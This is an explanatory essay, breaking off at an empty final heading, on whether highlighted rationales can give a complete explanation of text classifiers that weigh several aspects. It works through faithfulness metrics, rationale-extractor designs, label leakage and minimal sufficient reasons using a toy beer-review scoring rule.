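# Can highlighted text fully explain a classifier that weighs several aspects?

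## What would a complete explanation of a several-aspect decision contain?

A rationale is a selection of words from a text, usually highlighted, that a system presents as the reason for a classifier's decision. Highlights are quick to read, and a person who knows the subject can check them. But in *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) argued that "a single overall selection does not provide a complete explanation" when a decision weighs several aspects. They were considering product reviews, where people justify an opinion by weighing one reason for each aspect they care about, such as the taste, smell and look of a beer. Their model, ConRAT, extracts several excerpts instead of one. In his doctoral thesis, *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems*, Antognini (2022) made the point more softly, writing that one selection misses the many-sided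 nature of useful rationales.

Whether this claim is true depends on the meaning of "complete", which the 2021 abstract does not define. Most people who have read a mixed review will find the claim plausible.

### Basic terms

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative". It typically computes a number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe a lending case in which a model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the creditor refuses the loan if the estimate exceeds a limit. Applicants just over the limit and far over it are both refused, so explaining the class is different from explaining the score.

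A rationale is a mask, a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word dropped, so it marks words without grading them. One part of the model, the extractor, chooses the words, and another, the predictor, outputs the label from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer the word "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a human intention behind the selection that the model may not have. They accept part of the objection in their definition, which describes a highlight as "an incomplete description" of the decision process.

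An attribution gives each input feature, here each word, a signed number that measures how much it contributed to the output. It holds more information than a mask, but researchers often convert it to a mask by keeping only the *k* words with the highest numbers, which discards the signs and sizes.

A concept is a larger unit of explanation than a word. It is either a property that people can name, such as "smell", or a recurring theme that the model has learned on its own. Antognini and Faltings use the term for excerpts that deal with the same theme across many reviews. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that the field has not settled on a definition.

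An explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computed, is easily confused with its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that never took place, which they suggest may be the worst case. They also argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

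The usual tests of faithfulness for rationales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. The class stays fixed while the text changes:

- comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)
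- sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the rationale is deleted, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when the model is given only the rationale. A good rationale should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to a review being positive, 40 percent once the rationale is deleted, and 85 percent when given the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05, which are both fairly good scores.

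Results on real data are less clear-cut. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared words chosen at random with words chosen by LIME, a method that scores words by perturbing the text and observing how the output changes. They averaged over selections ranging from the top 1 percent of words to the top half. Deleting LIME's words lowered the probability by 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words.

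Shanklin and colleagues prove that two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They trace the conflict to the fact that a rationale has no fixed meaning. One reader may think the prediction depends on the highlighted words, while another may think those words are enough to produce it. These are different claims about the model, and both can be reasonable.

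Neither test requires a rationale to include everything the model weighed. In the human annotations for ERASER, a comprehensive rationale contains all the evidence that *supports* the output. If the classifier rates a review positive despite a complaint, the complaint is not supporting evidence. Deleting it would normally raise the probability of "positive", so a rationale that includes the complaint tends to get a worse comprehensiveness score than one that leaves it out.

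### Four requirements

For a decision that weighs several aspects, a complete explanation would show:

1. all the evidence used, including evidence that counted against the outcome;
2. the aspect that each piece of evidence concerns;
3. the direction and weight of each aspect;
4. the rule that combines the aspects into a decision, with its threshold.

Highlighting a phrase does not by itself show its aspect or direction. In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) discuss a beer with "grapefruit tones", which could refer to smell or taste and could be praise or criticism. A human reader can often tell from the surrounding text, but that is the reader's inference, and the model may have treated the words differently.

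Weights are even harder to guess, because people who agree on the aspects disagree on how much each should count. A 2006 blog post, *Beer Tasting and Rating*, describes the schemes of two beer-rating websites. BeerAdvocate gave taste 40 percent of the total and smell 20 percent. RateBeer gave each of them 20 percent and put 40 percent on a broad "overall" category. BeerAdvocate later changed its scheme so that appearance counted for 6 percent and smell for 24, according to All About Beer's *From the Thoughtful to the Troll, Every Beer Gets an Opinion*. The same sentences about a beer would lead to different totals under each scheme, but the highlights would look identical.

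A complete explanation would also state how the classifier combines the aspects. If it adds them up, an excellent taste can make up for a dull colour. If it requires every aspect to reach a minimum, nothing can make up for a colour that falls short. A list of the aspects and their importance does not show which rule the classifier uses.

This standard is stricter than the one most authors apply to rationales. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, an early and influential paper on neural extractors, required only that a rationale be short and suffice for nearly the same prediction. DeYoung and colleagues likewise expect a rationale to be sufficient and accept that it may not be comprehensive. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) goes further and requires that nobody be able to infer the correct label from the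 remaining words, but it also requires the rationale to be sparse, and it does not call for aspects, weights or a rule.

The law can also require less than a complete explanation. When a US lender turns down an applicant, it must state the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered and include every principal reason. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must therefore disclose the main evidence against the applicant, but not the weights or the combination rule.

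Completeness also has to be balanced against brevity, according to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of more than 300 papers on explainable AI. The review defines completeness as "the whole truth" and correctness as "nothing but the truth". At one extreme, an explanation could list every parameter and operation of the model, which would be complete but useless to almost everyone. At the other, a simple stand-in model could reproduce the outputs without showing how the original arrives at them. The four requirements fall between these extremes. They cover the decision in the terms a person would use to discuss it (aspects, weights, a rule) and leave out the arithmetic inside the network.

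Moshkovitz and colleagues would object to any fixed list, because they consider an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or decision logic for its intended use. A heatmap that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram may add nothing for a radiologist who has already found the lesion and wants to know about diagnosis or next steps. This is a fair point, and someone who only wants to check quickly that a classifier looked at the right paragraph doesn't need the weights. But a person who disputes a verdict, or wants to know what would have changed it, needs to know how the classifier weighed the aspects against each other. It is therefore hard to call an explanation of a several-aspect decision complete if it leaves this out.

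A mask of zeros and ones cannot record a weight, so highlights largely fail to meet the requirements for weights and rules. How much of these a reader can recover from the highlights by other means remains open. A mask can meet the requirement for all the evidence, because it can mark every phrase that counted, but finding out whether extractors do so takes logic and experiment.

### A running example

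A small artificial classifier makes these questions exact. It checks a beer review for four kinds of phrase and calls the review positive when

A + R + 2T − P ≥ 2.

A, R and T are 1 if a phrase praises the appearance, aroma or taste of the beer, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if a phrase faults the palate, which is the feel of the beer in the mouth, and 0 otherwise. The review in question contains all four phrases:

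| Phrase | Aspect | Symbol | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a lovely copper colour" | appearance | A | +1 |
| "a fresh, citrusy smell" | aroma | R | +1 |
| "tastes superb" | taste | T | +2 |
| "thin and watery in the mouth" | palate | P | −1 |

The score is 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the classifier labels the review positive. The table and the inequality together meet all four requirements.

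The weights for appearance, aroma and taste are plausible, since their ratio of 1:1:2 matches BeerAdvocate's 2006 scheme. Palate can only lower the score, unlike on any real rating site, so the example includes evidence that the classifier used but that counts against its verdict. The example's main advantage is that its rule is fully known, so anyone can say exactly what a given explanation leaves out. With a trained neural network, there is no known rule to check the explanation against.

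### The BeerAdvocate reviews

Much of the research on rationales and aspects uses beer reviews that McAuley and colleagues collected from BeerAdvocate. The dataset contains 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers by 33,387 users. Each review has free text and five ratings, for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression. According to Stanford's *Web data* page, the reviews run from January 1998 to November 2011, and Stanford no longer distributes them, at BeerAdvocate's request.

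McAuley and colleagues also wanted to know which aspect each sentence discusses. They first paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 reviews (9,245 sentences). The workers agreed with the researchers' labels only about 30 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The team then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Working independently, these two reached a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Telling a remark about taste from one about feel apparently takes some knowledge of beer. Later researchers, including Lei and colleagues and Antognini and Faltings, test their extracted words against 994 of these annotated reviews.

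The annotations cover only part of what a complete explanation would contain. In one sample review, of a strong dark ale, the sentence "Medium thick body with low carbonation." is labelled as being about feel. The label does not show whether the reviewer meant it as praise, although the feel rating of 4.5 out of 5 suggests so. The same reviewer gave 4 for look, 4.5 for smell, 4 for taste and 4 overall. The overall rating is a separate judgement, and nobody recorded how the reviewer arrived at it. So the data can show whether highlighted words fall in sentences about the right aspect, and the ratings suggest whether those sentences are favourable. The data do not include the true weights of the aspects or the true rule for combining them. They record what people wrote and how other people sorted it, so a match with the annotations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it does not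 show what the classifier did with the sentences.

### Two different tasks

Researchers have used these reviews for two tasks, and results from one often get quoted as if they bore on the other.

In one task, the model predicts the rating of a single aspect, and the rationale should explain that rating. Lei and colleagues show a beer review with five stars for look and four for smell, where the words to highlight for look are "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They trained a separate model for each of three aspects, on subsets of reviews chosen to weaken the correlation between ratings. For appearance, 96 percent of the words their best extractor selected were in sentences about appearance. This is a good result, but the model has little to weigh because the label concerns only one aspect. A rationale for appearance can leave out the beer's smell and still explain the rating.

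In the other task, the model predicts one overall label that depends on all the aspects together. The remark about smell may then be part of the reason, and the highlight that fully explained the look rating may leave out most of what decided the overall label. Antognini and Faltings's objection is about this task. Explaining each aspect's own label does not refute it, because when a separate model predicts each aspect's label, no explanation has to show how the aspects combine.

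Antognini's thesis treats the two situations separately, with one model that learns from a label for every aspect and another, ConRAT, that learns from a single label. The experiments in the 2021 paper combine them. Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT once, on the overall rating alone, and trained each competing extractor five times, once for each rating. They then compared every model's excerpts with the sentence annotations. The comparison is demanding for ConRAT because the competitors had more labels and an easier task. But it measures whether the excerpts match the aspects that people marked, and a model could score well without its excerpts accounting for the overall verdict.

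## How does a rationale extractor work, and what does it guarantee?

Most later rationale extractors follow the design that Lei and colleagues published in 2016. It joins two neural networks, an extractor and a predictor (they call them the generator and the encoder), which handle each text in four steps:

1. The extractor reads the whole text and computes, for each word, a probability of selecting it.
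2. It draws a mask *M* at random from these probabilities.
3. The model multiplies each word by its entry in the mask. The result is the rationale, *Z* = *M* ⊙ *X*, where *X* is the text as a list of word vectors and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Unselected words become zeros.
4. The predictor computes the label from *Z* alone.

The training data contain only texts and ratings, without the right words marked, so the extractor has to learn which words to select by using the predictor's performance on its selections. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses this two-part design.

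### The training objective

For a text *x* with rating *y*, the cost of a mask *M* is

cost = ‖*f*(*M* ⊙ *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁ Σ *M*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁|

where *f* is the predictor and *M*ₜ is the mask's entry for word *t*. Training adjusts both networks to lower the average cost over the masks that the extractor is likely to draw.

The squared difference is the prediction loss, which is small when the selected words are enough to predict the reviewer's rating. The λ₁ term increases with the number of selected words, which keeps rationales short. The λ₂ term increases with the number of switches between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

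These penalties discourage rationales that cover several aspects in separate phrases. In their beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A separate phrase in the middle of a text adds two switches, which carry the same penalty as four extra words. A two-word remark about a new aspect therefore adds the same penalty as extending an existing phrase by six words. Including the remark improves the training objective only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that penalty.

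Many later models penalise distance from a target length instead. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) penalises the gap between the share of words selected and a preset share, and *Learn from A Rationalist* does much the same but squares the gap. The researcher therefore decides roughly how much text to highlight, and a review that weighs five aspects gets about the same share as one that discusses only taste.

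Recent papers also tend to state the goal in terms of information. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes extractors as choosing the mask that maximises *I*(*Y*; *Z*), the mutual information between the label and the rationale, within limits on length and continuity. Mutual information measures how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

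*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the rationale, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mask cannot change *H*(*Y*), so maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising *H*(*Y* | *Z*). Training approximates this by minimising the prediction loss.

Both versions reward selecting words that predict the true label. Neither compares the resulting prediction with that of a classifier that read the full text. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the method as explaining the link between a text and its label, not the output of a particular model. Explaining an existing classifier requires a different procedure.

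### Training with yes-or-no choices

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A mask of zeros and ones blocks this calculation because it leaves the loss without a usable slope. For example, when a tiny change in the extractor's parameters shifts a word's probability of being selected from 0.70 to 0.71, the sampled entry usually stays at 1 and the loss does not change. Occasionally the entry flips to 0 and the loss jumps.

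The average cost changes smoothly with the probabilities, but calculating it exactly requires trying every possible mask. The average beer review has about 145 words, which allows more than 10⁴³ masks.

Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient by sampling, using a policy gradient method called REINFORCE. It relies on the identity

gradient of the average cost = average of [cost × gradient of log *p*(*M* | *x*)]

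The program samples a few masks, calculates the loss for each, and adjusts the extractor to make masks with lower loss more likely. These adjustments are correct on average but noisy. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of the 2016 model five times on single sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. With contiguous rationales, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

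Another remedy, the Gumbel-softmax, replaces the hard choice with a smooth one. The program adds random noise to a word's score and puts the sum through a steep S-shaped function, which gives a number close to 0 or 1. The noise comes from a fixed source outside the network, so a small change in the score produces a small change in the result, and the gradient can be calculated. But because the number is never exactly 0, a trace of every word would reach the predictor. The "straight-through" version, which *Learn from A Rationalist* uses, rounds the mask before the predictor receives it but calculates the gradient as if it had not, which makes the gradient slightly but systematically wrong.

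Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid the rounding trick with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each word, the extractor outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and the program then:

1. draws *u* evenly from between 0 and 1;
2. turns it into *k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*), which follows a Kumaraswamy distribution, a bell-, slope- or U-shaped curve between 0 and 1 depending on *a* and *b*;
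3. stretches the range slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1;
4. sets everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1.

With *a* = *b* = 0.5 and that range, the formulas give a 16 percent chance of exactly 0 and a 21 percent chance of exactly 1. Every step has a usable slope almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent works. There is also an exact formula for the expected number of selected words, so the researcher can aim for a chosen share of the text.

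HardKuma masks can contain fractions, even after training. If a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the model passes on a scaled-down version of that word. Bastings and colleagues count any word with a non-zero entry as selected, so plain highlights would not show which words were scaled down.

### The 2016 beer experiment

Ratings for different aspects of the same beer tend to rise and fall together. In the BeerAdvocate data, the correlation between pairs of ratings averages 63.5 percent, and between taste and the overall rating it reaches 79.1 percent. A model can therefore predict the smell rating quite well from the text about taste.

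Lei and colleagues reduced this problem before training. For each aspect, they fitted a simple linear model to predict its rating from the other four ratings, and kept the reviews where the prediction was furthest off. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They trained separate models for appearance, smell and palate, but dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50 percent.

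They then measured precision, the share of selected words that fall in sentences annotated with the right aspect. Bastings and colleagues later repeated the experiment with HardKuma. The models in the table selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
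| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Lei and colleagues, each word selected independently | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Lei and colleagues, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Bastings and colleagues, HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

These were impressive results for models that had never seen an annotated sentence. But precision penalises wrong words, not missing ones, so a model that selected a single word from the right sentence would score 100 percent. In preparing the data, Lei and colleagues also removed much of what makes an overall verdict hard to explain. They kept reviews in which the target aspect disagreed with the others and left out taste, the aspect most closely tied to the overall rating.

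Lei and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings of all the aspects from one selection. Even when the selection contained few words, the model's error was close to that of a model that read the full text. They reported only the prediction error for this model, so the result does not show how the selected words were distributed among the aspects.

### Certification of exclusion

The main attraction of this design is its guarantee that words outside the rationale contribute nothing to the prediction, because the predictor receives zeros in their place. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* calls this guarantee certification of exclusion.

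Attention weights, which many networks use to set how strongly each word counts, offer no such guarantee. A word with a low weight can still affect the output considerably. In a modern language model, even a word with zero weight may affect it, because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the vector for one word may contain information from every other word in the text. For the same reason, a rationale model has to apply its mask before the predictor starts mixing information between words. If it masked the vectors after mixing, the selected ones could carry information from words the reader believes were excluded.

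The guarantee is that if two texts differ only in their unselected words and are given the same mask, the predictor must output the same label for both. If a model's rationale for the copper-coloured beer omits "thin and watery in the mouth", the predictor did not mark the beer down for that complaint. Most explanation methods cannot guarantee this much, and it is useful for checking that, for example, an applicant's gender did not reach the predictor directly.

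### What the selection itself can reveal

The condition "give them the same mask" is important because the extractor has read the complaint. If rewording the complaint would make the extractor highlight something else, the complaint influenced the label. The guarantee that excluded text has no influence covers the predictor, but the extractor and predictor make the decision together.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, show how far this can go with two features. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the label is their sum. The selector follows this policy:

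| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | feature 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | feature 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | feature 2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor gets the sum right every time, although it never receives more than one of the two features, because it can infer the missing feature from the pattern of selection. Suppose the features stand for praise of the smell and praise of the taste. In the table's second row, a reader sees only the praise of the taste highlighted and cannot tell that the *absence* of praise for the smell also affected the label.

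Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of such leaks exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Changing the unselected words must never change the choice. This condition is so strict that an extractor violates it by comparing all the remarks in a review and highlighting the strongest one, because a stronger remark elsewhere would have changed the selection. Their leak-free method picks features in rounds and bases each round only on what it has already revealed, so it has to make its first pick without seeing any feature values.

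Training the extractor and predictor together can even reward the extractor for leaking the label through its choice of features. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) study joint training with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The extractor works out the class and encodes it in the position of the selected feature. For reviews, it could select nothing when the verdict is positive and the first word when it is negative. The predictor would be perfectly accurate and certification of exclusion would hold, but the highlight would be worthless as an explanation.

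Jethani and colleagues also demonstrated such a code in practice with L2X, a general feature-selection method with the same two-part design, which classified handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy from a single pixel. They did not test the 2016 text model, but its objective has the same general form. Its continuity penalty would not prevent such a code, since selecting one word causes at most two switches between selected and unselected words.

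Another of their proofs shows that an extractor can leave out features that only determine which other features count. For example, a blood test for heart injury may indicate whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The extractor can use the blood test to select the right image and then omit the test, because the choice of image already indicates to the predictor which one matters. A classifier could likewise use one aspect of a review only to determine which other aspects count, and that aspect would never appear in the highlights.

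For text models the evidence is weaker but suggestive. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a rationale model's decision using only the mask and none of the words. For the 2016 model, it was right 69 percent of the time on IMDB film reviews (chance is 50 percent) and 41 percent on news topics (chance is 25 percent), but no better than chance on medical trial reports. So the masks often contain information about the decision, although the experiment cannot show whether the predictor uses it. Liu and colleagues give an example, which they call cherry-picked, where the model correctly predicts a positive rating for a beer's appearance with only a full stop as its rationale. This is hard to explain unless the choice of what to highlight signals the rating.

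A highlight can also mislead when its words are sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that classify a mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. In the first model, the extractor has in effect decided the classification and passed on a word that is bound to produce it. A user can't tell from that highlight whether the product's sturdiness played a part in the decision, because the extractor may have taken it into account before picking "nice".

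### What happens to the selected words

Even if the extractor leaks nothing, the predictor is still an ordinary neural network. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they do not clearly understand how it uses the rationale to reach its label.

The beer example makes the gap concrete. Suppose a rationale contains all four phrases, and compare the original rule with one that gives taste no extra weight:

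- A + R + 2T − P ≥ 2
- A + R + T − P ≥ 2

The review scores 3 under the original rule and 2 under the other, so both give the label "positive" with identical highlights. If the reviewer had not mentioned the copper colour, the scores would be 2 and 1, and only the original rule would still give "positive". The highlights therefore don't show whether the label depended on the colour, which it did only under the other rule.

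### Selecting words for a trained classifier

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts. It scores each word by that classifier's attention weights or gradients and keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. It then trains a new predictor on these extracts alone.

FRESH performs well using only part of the text. On film reviews, its best version reached an F1 score of 0.94 with 30 percent of the words, compared with 0.95 for the full text and 0.87 for the best version of the 2016 model. On medical abstracts, it reached 0.68 with 10 percent of the words, compared with 0.73 for the full text and 0.53 for the 2016 model.

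FRESH guarantees that excluded text had no effect on the new predictor, which receives only the extracts. This guarantee does not cover the original classifier, which read everything and supplied the word scores. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that those scores need not be faithful to the original classifier. FRESH therefore replaces that classifier with one whose input is known, but it does not explain decisions the original has already made.

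High accuracy from a short extract also doesn't show that the extract reflects the model's reasons. Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the verdicts of 100 film reviews from extracts. The workers were right 92 percent of the time with continuous passages chosen by FRESH, and 84 percent of the time with continuous passages chosen at random. Much of a film review indicates the verdict, so many different selections are sufficient, and sufficiency alone cannot identify which of them reflects the model's reasons.

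Mask optimisation keeps the original classifier and searches for a mask separately for each text. Brinner and Zarrieß describe such a method, MaRC, in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. Each word gets a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, and the method blends the text *x* with a neutral input *b*, made of the padding symbols that language models learn to ignore:

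- rationale = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *b*
- remainder = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *b*

With the classifier fixed, gradient descent then adjusts the mask so that the rationale scores high for the chosen class and the remaining text scores low. A penalty on the average mask value keeps the rationale small. Each word's value also depends on its neighbours, which produces connected passages. Because the values can be fractions, the search avoids the problem of yes-or-no choices, but turning the mask into a plain highlight still requires a cut-off.

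On film reviews, MaRC agreed with human annotations better than the six other methods tested. Without the term for the remainder, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304. The search takes two to three minutes per text with BERT, a standard language model. Brinner and Zarrieß used the correct label as the class to explain. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies the method to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and uses the classifier's own prediction instead, which is necessary when the correct label is unknown.

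Unlike FRESH, MaRC explains the classifier that made the decision. But that classifier read the whole text, so MaRC can't guarantee that the words outside the rationale had no effect. Its objective also favors leaving complaints out of the rationale for a positive verdict, as the comprehensiveness score does. In the beer example, "thin and watery in the mouth" lowers the "positive" score of whichever part contains it, so the best mask leaves it in the remainder. The reader sees only compliments and can't tell that the classifier subtracted a point for the complaint.

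## Can a single selection contain every reason for a decision?

A trained extractor can miss a reason because its training went badly. The artificial beer classifier can be used to examine whether a selection of words would fall short even without such failures. Its rule is A + R + 2T − P ≥ 2, and the review that praises the appearance (A), aroma (R) and taste (T) but faults the palate (P) scores 3.

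### Two rationales with no word in common

Suppose a tester deletes everything except "tastes superb". The score is 2 and the label stays positive, so {T} is sufficient. If the tester instead keeps only the remarks about the copper colour and the citrusy smell, the score is again 2, so {A, R} is also sufficient. Both are minimal sufficient sets, because removing any member from either one would make it insufficient.

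| Selection | Score of the selection alone | Score of the remaining phrases |
|---|---|---|
| {T} | 2 | 1 |
| {A, R} | 2 | 1 |
| {T, P} | 1 | 2 |
| {A, R, T} | 4 | −1 |
| all four | 3 | 0 |

Deleting {T} or {A, R} turns the label negative, so both rationales also pass the comprehensiveness test. They tie on the numerical versions of the two tests, however the classifier converts scores into probabilities, because their scores are identical. Yet they share no words, and {T} suggests that the classifier used taste, while {A, R} suggests that taste played no part. An extractor with a length penalty would select {T} because it has two words and {A, R} has eight, but brevity is not evidence about what the classifier computed.

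Neither rationale includes the complaint about the palate. A rationale that does, {T, P}, combines the strongest point in the beer's favour with the only point against it. It scores only 1, while the phrases it leaves out score 2, so it fails both tests.

### Letting the unselected phrases vary

Deletion is only one way to test sufficiency. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three kinds of sufficiency. Baseline sufficiency, the kind used so far, requires the label to stay the same when every unselected feature is set to a fixed neutral value. Robust sufficiency requires the label to stay the same whatever values the unselected features take. Probabilistic sufficiency requires it to stay the same with at least a chosen probability when those values are random.

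In the robust test, each unselected phrase may be present or absent. In the worst case, the unselected compliments are absent and the complaint is present. {T} then scores 2 − 1 = 1 and fails, as does {A, R}. The selected compliments must be worth at least 3 to pass, so the minimal sufficient sets are now {T, A} and {T, R}. Neither set includes the complaint, because selecting it would only fix it as present, which is already the worst case.

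For the probabilistic test, suppose each unselected phrase is present half the time. Selecting {T} then keeps the label positive in 7 cases out of 8, and selecting {A, R} does so in 3 out of 4. Both selections meet a 75 percent threshold, but only {T} meets an 85 percent threshold. The higher threshold therefore gives a single minimal explanation, which omits the colour and the smell.

Programs usually search for a robust set by testing the features one at a time and dropping each one if the label is still guaranteed without it. If the program tests the colour first, it ends with {T, R}. If it tests the smell first, it ends with {T, A}. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the result can depend strongly on this order. A reader who sees {T, R} cannot tell that it includes the smell and omits the colour because the program tested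 the colour first.

### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, keep all the minimal sets instead of choosing one. They treat a classifier as a Boolean function, in which every feature is true or false. A sufficient reason is a minimal sufficient set under the robust test, and the complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the beer review, this is

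(T and A) or (T and R) = T and (A or R)

One of their examples has the same structure. Greg applies to a college that admits people who pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions. He has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The complete reason for admitting him is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience.

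The complete reason for a decision is a condition that can combine A, R and T with "and" and "or". A rationale is only a set, so a mask can record that all three are involved but not how they are combined.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that anyone can recover the full list of sufficient reasons from the formula. They also prove that if another input gets the same label without satisfying the formula, none of its sufficient reasons held for the original input. For example, a review that praises the colour and smell, does not praise the taste, and does not complain about the palate scores 2 and is positive, but it doesn't satisfy "T and (A or R)". Its only sufficient reason is praise of the colour, praise of the smell and no complaint about the palate. The original review did complain about the palate, so this reason did not hold for it. A highlight could not fully show this reason, because part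 of it is the absence of a complaint.

A feature is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. Here only T is necessary. Changing one necessary feature and nothing else always flips the label. For example, removing the praise of taste lowers the score from 3 to 1. Changing other features at the same time can restore the label, as in the review just described, but only for different reasons.

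Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason. By that standard, we can't say the beer review was positive because of the beer's taste, or because of its taste and colour. Yet most people would conclude from a highlight that the review was positive because of the highlighted aspects.

A later paper, *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022), derives a second list from the same formula. Darwiche and Ji call a minimal set of features a necessary reason if changing those features can flip the decision. For the beer review, these sets are {T} and {A, R}. The label turns negative if the review loses its praise of taste, or if it loses its praise of both colour and smell. The deletion test picked out the same two sets, but that is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. With a threshold of 1 instead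 of 2, any compliment would suffice alone, while flipping the label would require losing the praise of taste and one other compliment.

Showing only one sufficient reason can mislead people about bias. Darwiche and Hirth describe another admissions classifier that sometimes favours applicants from rich hometowns. Robin passed the exam, is a first-time applicant, has good grades and work experience, and comes from a rich hometown. Three of the five sufficient reasons for admitting Robin include the hometown. The decision is not biased, because the other two reasons omit the hometown and so Robin would have been admitted regardless of it. But the classifier is biased, because a protected feature in any sufficient reason proves that the decision for some other applicant depends on that feature. Someone who saw only "exam, grades, hometown" might wrongly think that Robin's admission depended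 on the hometown, while someone who saw only "exam, first application, grades" would have no hint that the classifier uses hometowns at all.

Despite its name, the complete reason does not meet the four requirements for a complete explanation. It gives neither the weights nor the evidence against the verdict. Compare the beer classifier with one that ignores the palate altogether:

A + R + 2T ≥ 3

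For this review, the complete reason is again "T and (A or R)", so the formula cannot show whether other evidence outweighed the complaint or the classifier did not use it.

The complaint deserves a mention even though the review is positive with or without it, because it weakened the case for that verdict. It removed two of the four sufficient reasons the original classifier would otherwise have had: the praise of taste plus the absence of a complaint, and the praise of colour and smell plus the absence of a complaint.

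### How many reasons there can be

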